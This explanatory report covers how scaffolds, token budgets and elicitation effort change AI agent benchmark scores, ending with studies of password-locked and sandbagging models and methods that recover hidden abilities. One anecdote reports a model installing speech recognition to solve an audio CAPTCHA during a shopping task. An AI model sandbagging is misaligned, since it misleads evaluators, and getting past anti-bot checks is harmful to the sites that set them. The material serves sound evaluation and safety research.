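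A scaffold's default time limit on commands can decide whether a model passes a task. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In two scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen, it wrote a command for the image editor GIMP that never closed the program. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the model received no further output and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out what had gone wrong, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed.

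A scaffold can also raise a score in a way that testers may not want. During a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated users. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to solve the check. Two of them ended the run there with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue. After the second message, Astra installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the check and completed the task.

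### One model in several scaffolds

Li and colleagues ran five models in four general-purpose scaffolds on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, which of the two leading models did better depended on the scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5, tasks solved of 63 | GPT-6 Astra, tasks solved of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

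Each task counted once, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between runs. Claude's lead of 8 percentage points in OpenHands has a standard error of about 9 points, if the two scores are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT's lead of 30 points in PI has a standard error of about 8 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table is good evidence that the scaffold changes the size of the gap, but weaker evidence that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

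The likely explanation is that models issue commands differently. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, so the lack of a default limit rarely hurt it. Kimi K3 often issued incomplete editing commands, and OpenHands ends a run after several identical errors, which stopped 48 of Kimi's runs across the three benchmarks. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three.

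Requiring each developer's own scaffold doesn't solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, gave Claude its best score on two of the benchmarks but fell 8 points behind OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, never gave GPT its best score. A more expensive scaffold isn't reliably better either. GPT scored 60% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

Other comparisons disagree about how large the effect usually is. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair test, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. However, tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds.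 *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, likewise found a modest effect on scores and a large one on running time.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the scaffold was changed. But when the researchers repeated a run of another model without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change half as large.

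Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much these effects weaken a ranking of models. They analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the ranking would probably hold with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. With t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts)).

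M is the variance between the models' underlying abilities. T is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. Adding tasks reduces T/t and the noise but does not change S/s.

Suppose M is 1, T is 1, S is 0.5 and E is 3.3. A test with 50 tasks and one scaffold has a reliability of 0.63. Running 200 tasks in that scaffold raises it only to 0.66, and unlimited tasks would give 0.67. Running the original 50 tasks in four scaffolds also takes 200 runs but raises reliability to 0.86.

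The real data show a similar pattern. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. These figures are uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues advise testers to decide first what the ranking is meant to show. A company that will use one scaffold can test with only that one, while a regulator who wants to compare the models themselves should require several.

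### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize gave the clearest demonstration of a scaffold effect in September 2026, when it published two very different scores for the same model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. Players have to discover what each action does and how to win, and their score depends partly on how many actions they use. People can solve all of the games.

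When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard did not allow custom scaffolds, because a scaffold can contain human solutions to a task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blamed the test conditions for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8%. When OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, Sol's score on the public games tripled, and it produced one-sixth as many output tokens. One feature keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and the other is compaction. Neither contains a solution to any game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings. According to The Decoder's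 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered this acceptable if they report the settings and cost clearly.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported results for GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own context-management features, which for Astra are the two OpenAI had tried with Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost on unpublished games at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

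| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness and come from different effort levels. When effort is equal, the gap is 36 points at the max setting and 80 at the low setting. The higher-scoring runs cost less at every level, so extra spending does not explain the gap. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences within a column mean little, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap six times in a row.

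The 62.7% figure can be compared with other models' scores in the same harness. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own coverage, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. That comparison attributes the whole gain to the new model, although part of it came from the software.

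The 99.9% figure supports the claim that Astra can solve these games when it has OpenAI's context-management features, and it is the better guide to what customers get from products that use those features. If the test concerned a dangerous ability, this would also be the figure to compare with a danger threshold, because someone misusing the model could turn on the same features. A tester who ran only the Standard harness would have underestimated the model's performance by more than a third.

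It is harder to say which harness gives the fairer ranking. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, but it may handicap a model trained to rely on retained reasoning. ARC Prize defends it by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reason to want models to pass, but it doesn't show that the conditions are equally hard for all current models. The Provider Adapter harness avoids this handicap, but a ranking based on it compares the companies' memory software as well as their models. ARC Prize has decided to report both scores under separate labels, much as some computer benchmarks publish results on two tracks.

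## Setting token, time and attempt budgets

A scaffold keeps running the model until the model finishes or reaches a limit that testers have to set. If they set it too low, the score partly measures how soon the scaffold stopped the model.

### What each limit restricts

A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Testers can also limit the number of turns (a turn is one response from the model, often with a command to run), the elapsed time or the money spent. They can limit how many fresh attempts the model gets and how many answers it may submit in each attempt. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, but this doesn't cap total spending. In the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly twice as much with reasoning effort set to none as at the maximum.

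How much an agent can do within a time limit depends partly on how fast the provider's servers are that day, and a turn limit favours a model that does more in each turn. The effect of a token limit depends on which tokens count. An agent usually rereads its conversation at every turn. If it has 50,000 tokens in view and writes 1,000 per turn, after 100 turns it has read 5 million tokens and written 100,000. A budget of 1 million total tokens would stop this agent after about 20 turns, but 1 million output tokens would let it run for 1,000. Providers store repeated text in a cache and charge less for it, so testers also have to say whether cached tokens count. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, counts them.

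Many published scores come without stated budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources, including developers' reports, leaderboards and benchmark papers. They found no token budget in 69%, no time limit in 77%, and no turn limit in 93%. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

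### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with a budget of 20 million tokens for a task can give the model one attempt of that length or 20 attempts of 1 million tokens each. A long attempt lets the model explore, test its work and fix mistakes. Short attempts give it fresh starts, which help if it often commits early to a bad approach.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

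1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The same model could therefore score 5% or 64% on the same task, depending on whether the score covers one attempt or 20. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates of this kind as the main statistic in its tests of models before release.

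The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has a 5% chance of success. That is reasonable for fresh attempts at a single task, but not when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but with 20 attempts per task it can be expected to solve 44% of the tasks at least once. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, it still solves only 5% with 20 attempts. Testers should therefore run the extra attempts instead of calculating their effect from an average.

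A success among 20 attempts is also useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, and users often lack the answer key that testers have. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, cites an earlier finding that, on tasks with no automatic check, common ways of picking one answer from many stopped improving after several hundred samples.

Whether long or short attempts work better can depend on the token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while having the model revise its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and revision solved 93%. The test was so small that each task accounts for almost 7 percentage points, but the gain from revision equals about five tasks.

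### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much difference larger budgets make. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold at high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

The researchers used five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of software repairs and FrontierMath of expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks expert questions from many subjects. HealthBench has models respond to medical conversations, and a marking model scores the responses against criteria written by doctors. The models had no tools on HLE or HealthBench.

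Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the software responded to every answer with the same message confirming that the answer had been saved. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and ended the attempt after a fully correct answer.

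The researchers scored each attempt by its best answer in both conditions. This suits a claim about what a model can achieve, but a user without an answer key may not know which answer is best. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the tested one, with the two feedback conditions combined. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget is the top of a range the researchers estimated from time and turn limits. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, to put all five on the same scale.

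| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

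Scores on TerminalBench rose little only because the tested budget was just 1.4 times the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. That is consistent with the table because AISI measured the gain from 1 million tokens, well below the top of the usual range.

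The FrontierMath result is the least certain. The test had only 12 problems, the gain varied widely (±11 points), and newer models may have seen these public problems in training. On HLE, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The lower figure better indicates what someone without the answers could gain.

On HealthBench, the performance of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge to do better, but the test conditions may also have limited their performance. Every attempt without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so the models never used most of the larger budget. A scaffold that let them consult medical references might have produced a different curve.

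Models scored higher on all five benchmarks when they could submit more than one answer. The gain from the first answer to the best ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on HLE. On HLE, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Models reached 90% of the gain within three answers on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but needed 12 or 13 on HLE. HealthBench scores rose 14.2 points even with a limit of 16,000 tokens, probably because several short answers fit within it.

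### Splitting the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues also used these runs to compare one long attempt with ten attempts that had a tenth of the budget each.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |

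Ten short attempts did better on average than one long attempt with the same total budget, but on the mathematics and software benchmarks they did so only near the full budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts beat one only when the total was at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million per attempt. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

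The large gains on HLE and HealthBench call for some caution because the comparison holds the token allowance equal, but not the number of tokens used. Most long attempts on these benchmarks ended early when the model repeated itself, so the ten short attempts may have used more tokens in total.

Marking errors can also inflate the result, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. This is a minor problem on HLE, where the marking model passed only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would add at most about half a point. HealthBench marking was much noisier. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the marking model's score was more than 0.2 too high for 17% of the answers checked and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average, but they don't when only one of ten attempts has to pass, because a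 single generous mark is enough. Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is therefore probably marking noise.

### Cyber tasks and the time horizon

The strongest evidence for large budgets comes from computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests run alongside Irregular, an AI security company. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful attempt until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI warned that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

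McFadyen and colleagues included two sets of AISI cyber results in their analysis. One covered 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The other covered *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models tested were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

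Budgets also affect a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the 80% time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. AISI also found that the trend across models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

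The July estimate of 14 hours is uncertain. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the longest task in the set took people 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extends beyond the tasks it tested. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The horizon clearly grows with the token budget, but the sevenfold increase is a rough estimate.

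A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. Suppose a model needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a cap of 2.5 million, it can finish tasks of up to two and a half hours but will fail all longer ones, even those it could complete with more tokens. On *The Last Ones*, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

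AISI compared the time humans take on a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed for it, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. It describes the relationship as roughly proportional, with a lot of variation, but its rounded figures rise faster than proportionally, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. In *Think Fast* (2026), which measured reasoning tokens separately, a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to about fifteen times as many tokens. A cap that is ample for short tasks can therefore be far too small for long ones, so a tester shouldn't base it on an average over the whole benchmark.

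### From a capability curve to a budget

A *capability curve* plots a model's score against the compute it was allowed to use. Testers can draw the curve without separate runs for every point by giving each attempt a large budget, recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and counting the successes that came within each smaller limit. METR points out that this gives the same result as separate runs only if the budget doesn't change how the model works. A model told it has 2 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 50 million, so METR recommends telling the model its budget. Testers can then check a few points on the curve with separate runs.

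The next step is to see whether the curve is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

They call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 60.0% to 60.2% over the last doubling of tokens equals 0.7 points per tenfold increase, so the curve has nearly levelled off, while a rise from 60% to 61% equals 3.3 points, which is above the threshold. This distinction is very fine for most tests. On TerminalBench, with ten attempts at each of 86 tasks, the threshold equals a gain of fewer than three successes over the last doubling.

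Testers also have to check why a curve levelled off, since a turn limit or poor memory management can flatten it too. The share of attempts that ran out of tokens helps them judge whether the token budget was the constraint. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of attempts without feedback ran out, which suggests that a larger budget would bring more successes. On HealthBench none did, so raising the budget alone would have had no effect.

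Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines *cost per success* as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, the cost per success is $200. AISI suggests calculating this figure at several budgets and finding where it is lowest. The cost per success is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, and it rises again at large budgets because failing attempts keep running.

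The table shows a made-up case with 100 attempts at a hard task and a price of $0.20 per million tokens. Each attempt runs until it succeeds or uses the whole budget.

| Budget per attempt, tokens | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 10 million | 8 | $198 | $25 |
| 25 million | 24 | $474 | $20 |
| 50 million | 30 | $854 | $28 |
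| 100 million | 32 | $1,554 | $49 |

Cost per success is lowest at a budget of 25 million tokens, which makes that budget useful for estimating what an attack would cost. But a tester who used it would report a 24% success rate, although the model can reach at least 32%. A budget chosen to minimize cost per success is therefore too small to support a claim that a model stays below a danger threshold.

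AISI is trying to define a *minimum informative budget*, found by raising the budget until the model's *reach*, the hardest tasks it can solve, stops growing. Failure at that point is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability. AISI hasn't published a numerical test for identifying this budget. One possible basis is McFadyen and colleagues' rule that a task is within reach only if the model solves it in at least two attempts, which is meant to exclude lucky successes. But testers may not want to ignore a single success when an ability is rare but dangerous.

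Any minimum informative budget, including one set in law, will need regular updating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, so a budget that was sufficient for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

A lower budget can be better for ranking models. AISI still uses 2.5 million tokens to track progress because its tasks would otherwise be too easy to separate the best models, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range. However, the same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models, and some models use tokens much more effectively. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million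 tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) instead compares security agents at fixed costs, which is more useful to a buyer.

METR describes several ways to summarize the curve of score against budget when testers can publish only one number. The score at a fixed budget is enough when the curve levels off early. There is no plateau score to report if the curve keeps rising, and the budget needed to reach a set score is undefined if the model never reaches it. The researcher Noam Brown wants developers to publish the whole curve. His *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* also calls for companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of compute.

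### Whether large budgets are worth the cost

A single attempt is usually cheap even with a large budget, though cost is the most common objection to large budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and paid up to $20 for most attempts, though some on harder tasks cost nearly $100.

Some published cost estimates have been far higher. One commentator put a 100-million-token attempt with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure prices every token at the output rate of $125 per million. Most of the tokens an agent uses are input, and at the input rate of $25 per million the same attempt would cost $2,500, before any discount for cached text. AISI later reported about $85 for a 100-million-token run with one of Anthropic's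 Opus models.

The expense comes from repeated runs. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. That is a small sum for a government institute or a leading developer, but a bigger problem for an academic group that tests many models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a cost of $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run. At $10 per run, they would have cost about $217,000.

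Testers can save money by repeating tasks fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, describes a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. It requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, so that testers don't miss a rare success. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% with little effect on the scores. These benchmarks included short-answer tests such as GPQA-Diamond, so the savings may be smaller on long agent tasks that testers already repeat only a few times. The program doesn't shorten individual attempts.

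Almost anyone can afford $10 or even $85, or $200 per success, so money is unlikely to hold back weaker misuse actors. They are more likely to lack a good scaffold or a way to check results, and they may be unable to retry freely. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, whereas 20 attempts against a real company might set off alarms. Testers can allow for these limits by reading the curve at a lower budget and counting fewer attempts, but only if they have measured the whole curve. Weaker actors also get access to better models over time. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

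Some evidence supports the objection that extra compute is useless when a model can't check its work. AISI says the gains seem largest in areas such as code and security, where a model can run a program or test an attack. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that longer outputs didn't improve scores on some image tests and sometimes lowered them. But HLE scores rose 8.3 points without tools or feedback, so testers can't assume that extra compute won't help just because a model can't check its answers.

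A large token budget on such a test also adds little to actual token use if the model stops on its own. On HealthBench, with a limit of 10 million tokens, at most 0.5% of attempts in either feedback condition used the full budget.

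## Deciding how much elicitation effort is enough

A model with a large token budget can still fail a task because it misuses a tool or submits its answer without checking it. Testers can often fix such problems with a better prompt, a better scaffold or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But testers can always try something else, so they need a way to decide when they have done enough.

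### From a baseline to the final run

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting the abilities of AI agents. It called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. They are still useful because they cover the whole process, including when to stop.

The tester needs a *tuning set* of tasks for trying out improvements and a *held-out set* for the reported score. A reasonable starting baseline is a model with at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and a scaffold that lets it reason in writing, run commands and manage long tasks. A new model should handle these basics at least as well as earlier ones. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the tester uses the one that performs best.

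The tester then runs the tuning tasks, reads the failed runs and works out why each one failed. METR sorts the causes into three groups.

| Cause of failure | Example | While tuning | In the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The scaffold cuts off the task instructions | Fix it or work around it | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
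| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: a fix for this task may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that works across tasks, or treat it as spurious | Leave it as a failure, unless the tester chose to treat it as spurious |

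Telling a spurious failure from a real one takes judgement. METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps making it in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure is spurious and a little training might fix it, but if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the tokens it needs, it has a real weakness in planning. When a browsing tool can't read one particular website, the failure may look like a bug, but METR classes it as a tradeoff because special code for that site wouldn't help anywhere else.

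The tester continues tuning until they have addressed every spurious failure and all the major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, the tester may also stop after addressing the five most important ones. The tester then runs the model on the held-out set.

An outside reviewer can check much of this from the transcripts. Each failed run needs a short explanation, and the failure must have a cause that the procedure doesn't require the tester to fix. METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the tuning set than on the held-out set suggests that the tester has fitted the setup to particular tasks. If the score falls after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, the tester may be trying to make the model look weaker.

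The AI Security Institute's checklist emphasizes experimental design more. The Institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They should also fix egregious failures, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. The Institute describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Completing the checklist is evidence of careful work, but a model may still need a technique that isn't on it.

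### Why the reported items must be separate

Tuning on the same items used for the reported score inflates that score. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts on 100 items, with one attempt per item. Each prompt would average 60% over many runs, but a single run has a standard error of, say, 2.8 points. The best of the ten scores will average about 64.4%, so if the tester reports it, more than four points are luck. With 100 equally good prompts, which an automatic search could easily try, the best score would average about 67%.

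Tuning can also overfit to specific test items. After reading a failed run, a tester may add a hint to the prompt that solves that problem but helps with no others.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the same items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets: 2 to 5 items for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Testers shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

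These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. A very large benchmark doesn't need 70% of its items for tuning. On a small one, the split leaves too few items for a precise score. A 25% share of 100 items is 25, and a score of 60% on those has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Splitting the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in the UK Institute's cyber tests this way would leave only 14 to 21 for scoring. The Network's guidance doesn't formally cover agent evaluations like these, though the Network says many of its practices apply to them.

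For small sets of expensive tasks, it's better to tune on other tasks of the same kind. METR's companion protocol from the same period suggests tuning on METR's public tasks and new tasks written by the testers, then using METR's unpublished tasks for the final score.

When an evaluation is meant to show that a model stays below a danger threshold, an inflated score does less harm because it errs on the side of caution. This is why METR can let testers repair spurious failures during the final run, which would be unfair in a ranking unless every model got the same help. Testers still need the held-out set, because a setup fitted too closely to the tuning tasks can do worse on new ones and understate the model's ability.

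### Matching the effort to the misuse actor

The AI Security Institute says that misuse actors differ in technical skill, computing power, and the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. Money matters mainly because it buys computing power, which allows longer runs, more attempts or several agents working together. Testers can also lack subject knowledge. A team without a virologist may ask a virology question badly or fail to recognise a good answer.

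Access limits what the other resources can achieve. Someone with an ordinary account can try many prompts and build a scaffold. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also train it further. METR therefore wants testers to consider whether the developer will publish the weights, whether someone could steal them, and whether employees could modify the model. Wide release also raises the effort testers must match, even if most users are unskilled, because many people will try different approaches and an amateur can copy a prompt or scaffold an expert has shared.

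For the same reason, evaluators often test a version of the model with fewer safeguards. A refusal counts as a failed attempt even if the model could have done the task. METR treats ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of training can probably remove them. Developers can supply a *helpful-only* version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. The Network asks testers to record whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempts to get around them.

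### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers have studied under-elicitation by hiding a known ability in a model and checking which methods recover it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On MMLU, this took a few hundred examples, probably because a single answer letter gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from a weaker model helped less, however many the researchers used.

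Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers recovered most of the performance on code. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model produced few correct answers to reward. This matters for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody may be able to write good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning would then be the main alternative.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Researchers from the UK Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which had hidden abilities, and the other team, the testers, had to identify those two. In the first 160 person-hours, the testers could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train the models.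 They classified one of the five models correctly. After 80 more hours in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

Recovering the abilities was much easier than identifying which models had them. Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task recovered the full performance of both models. The testers missed one model because they ran out of time to train it on the relevant task, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Training it on other tasks had no effect on its capture-the-flag score, since it underperformed only on those exercises. Removing refusals didn't help with either model, so a helpful-only version can still have a hidden ability.

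Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured recovery on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated it as

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 70% has recovered 75% of the hidden performance. Recovery can exceed 100% if the method raises the score above 90%.

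Their own method edits the model's internal activity as it runs. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers compare h when the model performs normally and when it underperforms, and find the direction v in which the two differ. They then replace h with

h − (h·v)v + tv,

where v has length 1 and t is the normal value along that direction. This leaves everything else in h unchanged. It takes only two to five pairs of examples to find the direction, but the testers need to have seen the model perform normally at least a few times. With a real model, they may have no such examples.

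The table combines the results of these two studies.

| Method | Source | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, including solved examples | Taylor and colleagues | Unreliable; some models with nothing hidden gained more than one of the locked models |
| Training the model not to refuse | Taylor and colleagues | None |
| Training on a different task | Taylor and colleagues | Much of it in the model that underperformed broadly; almost none in the other |
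| Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task | Taylor and colleagues | All |
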